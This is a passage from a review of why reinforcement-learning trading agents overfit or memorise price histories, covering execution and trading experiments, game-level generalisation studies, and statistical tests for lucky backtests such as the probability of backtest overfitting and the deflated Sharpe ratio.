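Zhang and colleagues trained a single agent for all the stocks. It had 30 minutes to sell shares equal to 0.5% of the previous day's trading volume, and it placed orders once a minute. They trained it on data from April to June 2022, chose its settings using July data and tested it on August data. Their simulator replayed snapshots of the order book at three-second intervals, with a delay before each market order and a price penalty for large ones. They measured cost as how far the agent's average selling price fell below the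 average market price in the same half hour, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A negative cost means the agent sold above the average price.

| Agent | Training cost | Test cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPO | −0.95 | 2.76 | 3.71 |
| Tuned PPO with CASH | −4.65 | −4.58 | 0.07 |
| Tuned PPO with CATE | −5.04 | −4.91 | 0.13 |

Selling equal amounts at regular intervals cost 14.10 basis points in the test month, so even plain PPO was a large improvement. On a sale of one million yuan, plain PPO would have brought in 276 yuan less than selling at the average price, and PPO with CATE would have brought in 491 yuan more.

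In the artificial market, the encoders lowered the training score, as one would expect of a regulariser, but on the order books they improved the training result as well as reducing memorisation. CASH cut PPO's test cost by 7.3 basis points. About half of this came from a smaller gap between training and test results, and the other half from better performance on the training data. Predicting trends and spreads apparently helped the agent find patterns that plain PPO had missed. The agent also behaved sensibly, offering its shares at a higher price when it predicted a higher price trend.

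To separate the effect of using fewer numbers from that of choosing predictive ones, the researchers replaced CASH's eight predictions with eight principal components, which summarise the present observations as fully as possible without regard to the future. PPO's test cost fell to 0.94, with a gap of 1.66. Compression alone therefore gave about a quarter of the benefit of CASH.

A method that Fang and colleagues published in 2021 uses future prices less carefully, training the agent to imitate a teacher that has access to all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, its average training cost was −4.91, almost the same as that of PPO with CATE, but its test cost was 11.87. The training cost had a standard deviation of 16 between runs, so its closeness to CATE's is partly accidental. Still, the teacher sells at the exact peak, and the agent can imitate that only by memorising when the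 peaks occurred.

The results also held when Zhang and colleagues trained on June 2021 and tested on August 2021. Plain PPO had a test cost of 3.27, compared with −3.85 with CASH and −4.30 with CATE. But each of these tests covers only one month, and the negative costs depend on the simulator's rules for when a limit order is filled. The ranking of the agents is more reliable than the exact costs, since all of them traded under the same rules.

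Their test on bitcoin futures is harder to believe. The agent chose every 15 minutes whether to bet on a rise or a fall. Over the five-week test, an ordinary agent lost money, while agents with CASH or CATE had a *daily* Sharpe ratio of about 2.6, which is roughly 49 when annualised over 365 trading days. On the same basis, an agent that correctly predicted the direction of every daily move in a random walk would have a ratio of about 25. A figure as high as 49 suggests a problem with the simulation or the calculation.

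### Doubling the data

If too little data causes memorisation, more data should reduce it, as it did in the artificial market. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Chinese stocks by training on six months of data (about three million samples) instead of three. For this test they replaced PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible action and chooses the one with the highest value.

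The plain DQN agent's test cost rose from 5.92 to 6.24 basis points, while its gap fell from 3.89 to 3.63. With CATE, the test cost fell from 0.01 to −0.80 and the gap from 2.88 to 2.37. The researchers conclude that more data alone does not prevent overfitting, because agents would need far more than is available.

The experiment is a weak test of this conclusion. The plain agent's test cost had a standard deviation of about 3 between runs, so a change of 0.3 in either direction could easily be chance. Doubling the data is also a small increase compared with the tenfold one that cut the gap from 2.63 to 0.93 in the artificial market. The three million samples are far from independent, since the 100 stocks often rise and fall together and successive minutes share most of their recent history. Still, the result shows that the amount of extra data a researcher can easily get may make no visible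 difference.

### A market with a known best strategy

Brini and Tantari (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns*, wanted to separate two explanations for poor trading results: the prices contain no signal, or the algorithm cannot learn the signal that is there. They simulated a single asset whose return *y* has a predictable part and a random part:

$$y_{t+1}=B f_t+u_{t+1}$$

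The factor *f* drifts back towards zero, with a half-life of 350 steps in the simplest case. *B* sets the strength of the signal. Trading costs grow with the square of the amount traded. Economists had already derived the exact best strategy for this market. It calculates an ideal holding from the current factor and at each step moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it, because making the whole trade at once would cost too much.

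Brini and Tantari trained 20 DQN agents on simulated series of up to 300,000 steps and tested each on ten fresh series of 5,000 steps. The agents observed only the latest return and their current holding, whereas the best strategy uses the factor itself. Even so, after about half of the training, the agents' average profit on the fresh series was close to the optimum. PPO also reached this level, though its profits varied more.

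Ordinary Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of return, holding and action in a table, barely reached half of the optimal profit. Finer tables gave worse results, and the agents stopped making any profit as the number of entries approached the number of training steps. The dynamic-context theorems describe this problem, which arises because each entry needs its own data. It is a failure to learn rather than memorisation, since many of the agents in the harder two-factor version never traded. DQN avoided the problem because its neural network applies what it learns about one return to similar ones.

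So deep reinforcement learning can find a trading signal and use it on new data, but the conditions were favourable. In Brini and Tantari's charts, the best strategy has an annualised Sharpe ratio of around 10, far above what an ordinary investor could hope for. When they reduced *B* towards zero, the Sharpe ratios of both the agents and the best strategy fell. DQN also struggled when a factor was both very noisy and faded within ten steps.

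Brini and Tantari also trained their agent on 150,000 steps of data, or about 600 years if each step is a day. The series never repeated, so the agent met a new price change at every step. But DQN reuses stored experience, and with batches of 256, each step was used in about 256 updates on average, compared with roughly 96,000 in the replay training of Sood and colleagues. Brini and Tantari did not train any agent repeatedly on a short series, so their experiment gives little evidence of how quickly memorisation would set in. They note that nobody could collect this much daily data from a real market, and they suggest training on simulated prices first.

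Other work on problems with known solutions uses similar amounts of simulated data. *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (2026) gives its algorithm 150,000 simulated trajectories. In one test with two assets, the best portfolio holds none of the first, and the algorithm learned to leave it out.

### Longer histories and more indicators

*Feature Engineering in Reinforcement Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (van Oosterhout, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, varied the number of inputs instead of the amount of data. Its DQN agents traded euros against dollars once an hour. They used a small, medium or large set of indicators and saw the current value of each market indicator plus between 0 and 32 past hours of it. Everything else stayed the same.

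| Set of indicators | No past hours | 2 past hours | 8 past hours | 32 past hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 1.21 | −0.01 | −0.68 |
| Medium | 1.64 | −0.33 | −1.43 | −1.30 |
| Large | 0.39 | −2.43 | −0.91 | −2.60 |

These are average Sharpe ratios over five runs on the test data. Results were generally worse with longer histories. Agents with many inputs often reached higher Sharpe ratios in training, which is consistent with memorisation. The largest version had about 300 inputs (nine market indicators at 33 points in time) but only about 6,500 hours of training data.

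Still, the thesis deserves little weight. The standard deviation between runs was usually around 2, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1. When the agent was given 32 hours of history instead of none, the drops in the medium and large sets were about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive, but the drop in the small set was only about one. Listing the same inputs in a different order changed the average Sharpe ratio from 0.58 to −0.37. The test period was also less than three months long, and the euro fell during it. Betting against the euro throughout gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.9, higher than the average of any version of the agent.

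Extra inputs sometimes help. When Zhang and colleagues compared designs for their PPO agent, adding technical indicators to the raw order book lowered the average cost by about 0.3 basis points. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of energy-storage trading, changed only the inputs of a DQN variant. With absolute features alone, the agent did well on validation data but poorly on later prices and in other European markets. Adding relative features and forecasts made it much more competitive. One possible reason is that an absolute price level can identify a particular month of the training data, whereas a price relative to its recent past can recur in any month. If so, the kind of input matters at least as much as the number of inputs.

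### How many game levels an agent needs

Researchers who train agents to play video games met the same problem earlier and could measure it more precisely, because a computer can generate as many new levels as they want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and those trained on 16,000 still overfitted noticeably. Agents that met a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all, performed best.

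*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 16 different games, found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. One of its experiments closely resembles historical replay. Agents played the same levels in the same order in every episode, and moved on to the next level only after completing the current one. In most of the games, they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

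Adding levels beyond a certain number raised the *training* scores in many of the games, whereas adding training data lowered them in the artificial market of Zhang and colleagues. A skilled player can complete nearly every game level, so an agent gains nothing by memorising a level instead of learning to play. General skill also helps it with training levels it has not yet mastered. In a market, an agent that remembers the price path can earn far more than the most skilled trader without hindsight, so training always rewards memorising.

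Remedies from games may also transfer poorly to trading. In the coin game, making some of the agent's actions random improved generalisation more than any standard regulariser did. Cobbe and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in environments that are already highly random, as financial markets are.

Newer work still finds that agents need many different training tasks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents that plan ahead with a standard agent that does not. The standard agent could match the planners on new tasks only if every training episode used a different task. Developers of large language models now build this variety on a large scale. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes tens of thousands of training environments in more than 20 domains.

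The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained language models on 20,000 programming problems, either all of one type or 5,000 from each of four types. Models trained on the mixed set did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), further training with one or four objects made a robot policy worse at handling unfamiliar objects, while training with eight made it better. The paper recommends adding the kind of variety that the robot will face later. A trading agent usually has to handle a future period, and data on a hundred stocks from the same three months covers many companies but only one period of market history.

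## Statistical tests for lucky backtests

The experiments so far concern what a single agent learns. But a researcher trains many agents, with different random seeds, network sizes, learning rates and reward functions, and reports the one with the best backtest. Even if none of the agents has memorised anything, the reported one was probably lucky. This is selection by luck, one of the four causes of failure described earlier, and its expected effect on the best backtest can be calculated.

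### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

The number of trials grows quickly. Combining four reward functions, five network sizes, five learning rates and ten seeds produces 1,000 agents. Suppose all of them have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, that their results are independent, and that the backtest covers five years. Each measured annual ratio then varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. About half of the agents show a profit, and a few show a large one.

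Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best of *N* such results, measured in standard errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max{}_N]\approx(1-\gamma_E)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma_E\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and γ_E ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. For 1,000 trials the formula gives 3.26, and the exact value is 3.24. The best backtest should therefore have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.447 ≈ 1.45. A Sharpe ratio that high would be strong evidence of skill if only one strategy had been tried.

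| Independent trials | Best result in standard errors | Best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data that bring the best ratio down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 24 |

The first few trials inflate the best backtest result the most. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, after 45 independent trials of worthless strategies, the best one is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest.

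Agents trained on the same prices are not independent, of course. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio from 1,000 trials falls by a factor of √0.5, from 1.45 to 1.02. So correlation shrinks the problem but leaves a good deal of it. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measures the size of a search by its effective number of trials,

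$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

where *K* is the actual number and ρ the correlation between two trials' results. The effective number equals *K* for independent trials and 1 for identical ones. When trials fall into families of similar strategies, the best result grows roughly with the square root of its logarithm. But this number doesn't belong in the formula above for every pattern of correlation. In the example with correlations of 0.5, it is about 4, while the expected best result is that of more than 50 independent trials.

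A single run of the winner on fresh data is still a fair test, however many agents competed, but the data are seldom fresh in practice. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers often had access to the withheld data. They argue elsewhere that experienced researchers also know how markets behaved during the withheld period and may design a strategy accordingly. For example, someone building a trading agent today knows that stocks crashed and recovered in 2020.

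### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection procedure itself. They calculate how often the best trial on one half of the data ends up in the bottom half of the ranking on the other. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the returns in a matrix, with one row per period and one column per trial. Every trial gets a column, including the failures.
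2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, each covering consecutive periods.
3. Use half of the blocks to select a trial and the other half to evaluate it. Repeat this for every possible choice of blocks. Four blocks give 6 splits and sixteen give 12,870.
4. In each split, find the trial with the best result on the selection blocks. Then find its rank *r* on the evaluation blocks, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
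5. Calculate the relative rank ω = *r*/(*N* + 1) and its logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative if the trial ranked below the median. The share of splits with a negative λ is the probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO.

Suppose a researcher tests four agents over four quarters. For simplicity, the researcher measures performance by the sum of quarterly returns, in percent, instead of the Sharpe ratio.

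| Agent | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Agent A has the best year, so the researcher would normally report A. The six splits give a less flattering picture:

| Selection quarters | Winner | Return there | Return in the other two quarters | Place there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
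| Q1, Q2 | A | 8 | −1 | last |
| Q1, Q3 | A | 3 | 4 | first |
| Q1, Q4 | A | 6 | 1 | third |
| Q2, Q3 | B | 6 | −3 | last |
| Q2, Q4 | A | 4 | 3 | first |
| Q3, Q4 | D | 5 | −3 | last |

In four of the six splits, the agent that won in the selection quarters came third or last in the other quarters, so the PBO is 67%. On average, the winners earned 5.3% in the selection quarters and 0.2% in the others, where an agent picked at random would have earned 2%.

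If all the trials are independent and worthless, the winner's later rank is random and the PBO should be about 50%. Bailey and colleagues checked this on a four-year random walk, using 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on fixed days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. They then added a real pattern by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

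A high PBO can also mean that a good strategy is present but hard to pick out. In another simulation, one trial had a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 1,000 days and 99 others had ratios of exactly zero. The PBO was 70–80%. It fell to 40–50% with twice as much data, and to 10–20% when the good trial had a ratio of 2. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the researchers forced the 99 ratios to be zero over the whole period, so any worthless trial that did well in one half had to do badly in the other. The PBO is also high when all the trials are about equally good, even though choosing any of them would do no harm.

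The result depends on which trials the matrix includes. Leaving out failed trials distorts the ranks, and so does adding hopeless ones, because they push the winner above the median. Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO, since that would be another form of overfitting.

For reinforcement learning, the returns in the matrix must come from data the agents did not train on, because the procedure measures luck in choosing among agents and cannot detect memorisation within each one. If the returns came from the training path, the agent that had memorised it best would win on both the selection and evaluation blocks in nearly every split, and the PBO would be close to zero.

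### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the winner's Sharpe ratio directly. Instead of comparing it with zero, they compare it with SR₀, the best ratio to be expected from worthless trials. SR₀ is the expected maximum from the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The deflated ratio is a probability:

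$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{S-\text{SR}_0}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{T-1}\left(1-gS+\frac{(k-1)S^2}{4}\right)$$

where *S* is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, *s* is its standard error, *T* is the number of returns, and *g* and *k* are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. Both Sharpe ratios are per period. The standard error grows when the strategy has occasional large losses, which make a measured ratio less reliable. With 1,000 independent trials over five years, SR₀ is about 1.45 a year. A winner with a ratio of 2 is then only 1.2 standard errors above the threshold, giving a DSR of about 0.89. It would need a ratio of about 2.2 to reach 0.95, whereas a strategy tested alone would need only 0.74.

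In simulations by López de Prado and colleagues, corrections of this kind did better than ordinary *t*-tests and the usual adjustments for multiple testing. They still require good records. *VST* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 portfolios. It could calculate SR₀ but not the full deflated ratio, because the system had saved each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not its returns. The portfolios were also correlated, so the SR₀ threshold was too strict by an unknown amount.

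### Deep reinforcement learning on ten cryptocurrencies

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) used the PBO to decide which trading agents to reject. Their agents traded ten cryptocurrencies every five minutes and paid 0.3% on each trade. The training data ran from 2 February to 30 April 2022. The test data ran from 1 May to 27 June and included two crashes.

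For their main method, they split the training period into five stretches, then trained on three and validated on the other two, in all ten possible ways. Each trial used one of 2,700 possible combinations of six settings, such as the learning rate and network width. They ran 50 trials per agent, reasoning that if at least 5% of the combinations are good, 50 random draws have a more than 90% chance of including a good one. They then divided the matrix of validation returns into 14 blocks, calculated the PBO, and rejected any agent with a PBO of 10% or more.

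They applied this method to PPO and two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. For comparison, they also tuned PPO with a single walk-forward split and with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which validates on one stretch of data at a time.

| Strategy | PBO | Verdict | Return, 1 May to 27 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, combinatorial splits | 8.0% | accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold | 7.9% | accepted | −55.5% |
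| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | rejected | −49.4% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | accepted | −59.1% |
| SAC | 21.3% | rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal weights | | | −47.8% |
| S&P cryptocurrency index | | | −50.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but only one of the three agents that passed their overfitting test supports this. The other two lost more than an equal-weight portfolio, and the agent with the lowest probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) lost more than the rejected walk-forward agent. Even if PBO were unrelated to later returns, the best of the five agents would have had a 60% chance of being among the three that passed.

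Gort and colleagues also treat their 10% threshold as the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound agent, but the PBO is a share of splits, so comparing it with 10% does not guarantee that error rate. All five agents would have failed at the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues describe as customary. The way the matrix was built probably lowers the PBO estimates too. Each column averages the returns from ten validation sets, position by position, and these sets share many days. Returns from one day can therefore enter both the selection half and the evaluation half of a split, which makes the halves agree more than they should.

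### What eight weeks can show

The test period lasted 58 days, or 0.16 years, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.5. An agent would need a measured ratio of about 5 to be two standard errors above zero. Among 50 independent agents with no skill, the expected best ratio is about 5.6. Having 16,704 five-minute returns hardly reduces the standard error, which depends on the length of the test period in years rather than on how finely it is divided.

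When a market halves in eight weeks, the ranking also depends heavily on how much cryptocurrency each agent held. The successful PPO agent's returns were about half as volatile as those of an equally weighted portfolio. A portfolio with half its money in cash and the rest spread equally over the ten currencies would have been about as volatile as the agent's, but would have lost about 24% rather than 35%.

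The agents also relied on information from the test period. They sold everything and stopped buying whenever an index of cryptocurrency volatility passed 90.1. Gort and colleagues set this threshold to the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, which nobody could have known on 1 May. The equal-weight portfolio did not use this rule. The experiment shows how to calculate a PBO for deep reinforcement learning, but it gives almost no evidence that rejecting agents with a high PBO improves later returns.

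### Choosing settings on generated paths

The PBO is calculated by rearranging a single history. A researcher can instead fit a model to that history, generate many artificial price paths, and choose the settings with the best average result across them. *Backtesting on Synthetic Data*, a chapter of the textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, recommends this because a strategy chosen on many paths is less likely to be fitted to chance patterns in one. Bailey and colleagues agree that it helps to see a whole distribution of results, but object that the model may itself be overfitted or may miss important features of the market.

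Sun and Lyuu tested the idea with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns to produce paths that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They used simulated markets so they could compare results on generated paths with results on paths from the true process. In one market, prices followed geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of stock prices, with an upward drift. In the other, prices kept returning to a fixed average. They tried 100 settings each of the monthly and moving-average rules described earlier. A setting passed if its Sharpe ratio was positive on more than 75% of the paths where it traded often enough to judge.

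| Market and rule | Passed on true paths | Passed on GAN paths | Passed on both | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward drift, monthly | 28 | 8 | 6 | 76 |
| Upward drift, moving average | 50 | 41 | 32 | 73 |
| Returning to average, monthly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Returning to average, moving average | 40 | 40 | 39 | 98 |

The share of matching verdicts makes the first row look better than it is. Of the 28 settings that should have passed, 22 failed on the GAN's paths. Rejecting all 100 settings untested would have given 72 correct verdicts, almost as many as the GAN's 76. The perfect score in the third row is just as uninformative, because no setting there should have passed. The last row is much stronger evidence, because the GAN's paths separated good settings from bad ones almost perfectly.

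One possible reason for the difference is that the GAN could not produce a price above the highest one in its training data. This matters little if prices keep returning to an average, but it can hide the profits of holding an asset that keeps rising. When Sun and Lyuu ran the generator beyond the 100 steps they had trained it on, the average log price drifted further below the true line, and after about 250 steps it began to decline.

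The generator also had far more data than a real market would provide. It learned from 10,000 independent paths, whereas cutting ten years of one stock's prices into months gives 120. A generator trained on only 100 paths matched the average and variance of its training data about as well. The researchers note that it could have done so by memorising those paths. If a generator has memorised the historical prices, testing a strategy on its output is much like testing it on those prices again. The experiments used no real prices or reinforcement-learning agents, so they support the method only for simple rules in markets the generator can learn well.

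### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently compared these methods but have not settled on one. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a 2024 comparison in which combinatorial cross-validation reduced overfitting more than walk-forward testing did. The version tested also removes training observations that overlap in time with the validation data. Walk-forward testing remains the industry standard because it imitates real trading, where an agent can train only on data from before the period in which it trades.

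Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied several tests to the same search. Large language models proposed trading strategies for 453 American stocks and for 39 exchange-traded funds, and the system automatically recorded every strategy it tried. As the search went on, the best Sharpe ratio rose, but the threshold for the deflated ratio rose faster. None of the strategies passed, whichever of the two language models was used, in searches of up to 100 candidates. Simple passive portfolios did pass, so the tests did not reject everything. Some of the rejected strategies may still have had a small advantage, because Gencay calculates that confirming even a moderate one can take decades of data.

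Gencay also deliberately included a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the PBO test. Both tests check whether luck could explain a result, and luck could not explain a ratio of 35. The agent that memorised a random walk in the earlier example had a training Sharpe ratio of about 21, so its training returns would pass for the same reason.

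Nikolopoulos proposes a check for such errors. The researcher runs the entire procedure, from preparing the data to choosing the winning agent, on artificial markets whose returns are unpredictable but otherwise resemble real ones. If the winner still earns significant profits in walk-forward testing, something in the procedure is wrong, such as a leak of future prices into the agent's observations. The check can raise false alarms, because Nikolopoulos finds that the usual test statistics signal a profit too often when the walk-forward period is as short as a year. A procedure that passes may still find nothing in real prices, and its winner's results still need correcting for the number of trials.

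## Results on later market data and in published reviews

The statistical tests above estimate how much of a good backtest could be luck. They don't measure how often trading agents fail on later prices, and the published evidence on that is incomplete.

### Two reviews of 167 studies

Two reviews of reinforcement learning in finance are easy to confuse because each covers 167 studies. Pippas and colleagues published one in 2025. Hoque and colleagues published the other in December 2025, selecting their studies from 1,923 distinct publications found in a search. Because the reviews survey the same field, their samples probably overlap, and adding the two totals would count many studies twice.

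Their conclusions also seem to differ. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) cites the survey by Pippas and colleagues as evidence that weak evaluation is widespread in the field. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally beats traditional methods, with modest gains in 45 studies of portfolio management and substantial gains reported by most of the 62 studies of algorithmic trading. Both conclusions can be true, because if many researchers evaluate their agents badly, most can report success even if the agents would earn nothing on new prices.

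Hoque and colleagues tried to validate their findings with 167 imaginary studies. These showed the same statistical patterns as the real studies, but they were generated to do so and therefore provide no evidence about real agents. Hoque and colleagues also found no significant difference between agents whose training data included a recession and agents whose data did not (p = 0.60), and they suggest that reinforcement learning may be robust to different market regimes. The result only weakly supports this, because a comparison of such uneven studies could easily miss a real difference.

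Better figures on how researchers test their systems are available in a neighbouring field, trading agents built on large language models. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, examined 80 of these agents. Of these, 50 had a chronological split between training and test data, 47 had explicit trading costs, and 48 had controls for *survivorship bias*, which arises when a dataset leaves out companies that failed. An earlier version of the survey, quoted by Zhu and Cai, found two proper splits and one explicit cost model among 19 systems. Practice may have improved since then, but the later search covered only one preprint server, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

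### Three tests on later prices

Individual tests are more informative than tallies of reported success if their design is clear. Aarnio's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Turku, *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, compared three common algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDPG, with an equally weighted portfolio. The agents divided money among ten large American companies. They were trained on data from 2010–2019 and tested on data from 2020–2024, which included the pandemic crash.

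In *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) describe an entry in a competition where a program had to bet each day on a rise or fall in Tesla shares or Bitcoin, or stay out. They trained four algorithms on data up to the end of 2022, chose settings on data from January 2023 to August 2024, and tested the trained algorithms from August 2025 to 12 April 2026. The table lists these two studies alongside Sood and colleagues' comparison with mean-variance optimisation.

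| Test | Length | Training runs | Trading costs | Benchmark and its Sharpe ratio | Agents' Sharpe ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US stocks | 5 years | several seeds per algorithm | 0.10%, in the reward | equal weights, 1.08 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| US sector indices | ten tests of 1 year | five seeds per test | none | mean-variance, 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Tesla | 8½ months | one reported run per algorithm | 0.2% in training, none in the test | buy and hold, 0.61 | 0.24 to 1.44 |
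| Bitcoin | 8½ months | one reported run per algorithm | 0.2% in training, none in the test | buy and hold, −0.87 | −0.85 to 0.23 |

In the Turku thesis, an equal-weight portfolio returned 20.9% a year and had a higher Sharpe ratio than all three agents. The differences were well within the range of chance (p-values between 0.46 and 0.51), so the thesis doesn't show that the agents were worse than equal weights. A five-year test could also have missed a moderate advantage. The results do show that a rule that learns nothing can match or beat a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 or 0.9, which looks respectable on its own.

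The success reported by Sood and colleagues depends heavily on the method they compared their agents with. This mean-variance method estimated each sector's average return from the previous 60 days. For a sector with a volatility of 20% a year, such an estimate has a standard error of 20%/√(60/252), or about 41 percentage points a year. The method's portfolios were therefore based largely on noise, while the agents had trained on five years of data.

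The results table in that study does not include a passive portfolio. The agents returned an average of 12.1% a year and the mean-variance portfolio 6.5%. Over the same ten years, the S&P 500 rose from about 1,258 to 4,766, or roughly 14% a year before dividends. Holding the index would have earned more than either strategy, though probably with larger swings than the agents' portfolio. The agents may have had a better Sharpe ratio than the index, but the study does not test that.

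### The Tesla and Bitcoin agents

Neagu and colleagues report returns for all three periods, so it is possible to see where the performance disappeared. These are the total returns of their PPO agents, with those of buy and hold after the slash:

| Asset | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 114,462% / 7,634% | 170% / 106% | 2.5% / 16.5% |
| Bitcoin | 256,989% / 3,518% | 190% / 289% | −33.8% / −34.3% |

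The researchers mainly blame a change of regime, because Bitcoin rose strongly during validation and fell during the test. But the switch to falling prices cannot explain the PPO agent's earlier loss during validation, which memorisation can explain. During training, the agent's wealth grew by roughly two-thirds a year relative to holding Bitcoin. During validation it fell 25% behind, although Bitcoin was rising, as it had for long stretches of the training period.

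The agents had also been trained on falling prices, including Bitcoin's 83% fall in the crash that ended in 2018 and another of 64% in 2022. The change of regime probably hurt performance through the choice of settings. Neagu and colleagues selected each agent by its Sharpe ratio in a validation period when prices mostly rose, which favoured agents that stayed invested. They suggest that walk-forward validation over several kinds of market would have reduced the problem, but they did not have time for it.

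Luck in the selection may also have played a part. They tried 180 settings for each algorithm and asset. The validation period lasted 19 months, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio was about 0.8. With that error, the best of 180 independent agents whose true ratio was zero should have a validation ratio of about 2.2. The four agents they selected for Bitcoin had validation ratios between 1.43 and 2.11. This comparison is rough, because the 180 agents were not independent and many profited from the rise in Bitcoin.

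They took two precautions against overfitting. Each training episode began on a random day, so that the agent would not always see the same sequence from the start. They also replaced the ordinary reward with the agent's return minus the market's:

$$r_t=\log\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}-\log\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}$$

where *V* is the value of the agent's portfolio and *c* the price of the asset. Neither precaution removes the incentive to memorise. A random start changes where an episode begins, but the same return still follows each date. As for the reward, the agent cannot affect the market's return, so subtracting it lowers every policy's total by the same amount. Neagu and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same. The subtraction makes learning less noisy but rewards memorisation as much as before. They credit both precautions with reducing overfitting but report no comparison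 without them.

DDPG had the best test results, returning 55% on Tesla and 1.6% on Bitcoin, but nobody could have known in advance that it would do best. The researchers had already chosen deep Q-learning for the live competition because it had the highest validation Sharpe ratio on both assets, and they kept that choice after seeing the test results. Deep Q-learning beat buy and hold on both assets, returning 53% on Tesla and losing 23% on Bitcoin.

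These are real successes on later data, but the evidence is weak. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from eight and a half months of data has a standard error of about 1.2. The Tesla agent first bet against the shares as they rose, and by November it had lost about a quarter of its money. It then switched to betting on a rise and finished far ahead. A result that depends on one or two such switches could easily have been a loss.

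### Other assets or later dates

All three tests used later dates. Researchers sometimes test on assets withheld from training instead, which detects different faults. The study by MohammadpourAzari and colleagues does this carefully, although it does not use a reinforcement-learning agent. A linear regression predicts which stocks will do better than the rest, and a separate controller decides whether to follow the prediction, do the opposite or ignore it.

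The researchers developed the system on 24 stocks, mostly in energy, materials, mining and utilities. Before looking at any returns from the test stocks, they fixed every setting of the main trading rule, which traded against the predictions. They then tested it on 82 other companies over the same dates, from February 2017 to September 2025, with a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded. The rule returned 13.9% a year, compared with 14.4% for an equal-weight portfolio, and their planned test found no significant advantage (p = 0.83). Following the predictions returned 14.0% a year, also less than equal weights.

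Because the dates were the same, a change in the market over time cannot explain this failure. The direction of the trades may have suited only the original 24 stocks, or the predictions may have contained nothing an investor could use. The second explanation is plausible because the predictions had not raised returns above those of an equal-weight portfolio even on the development stocks. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues also point out that success on this test would have shown nothing about a later regime.

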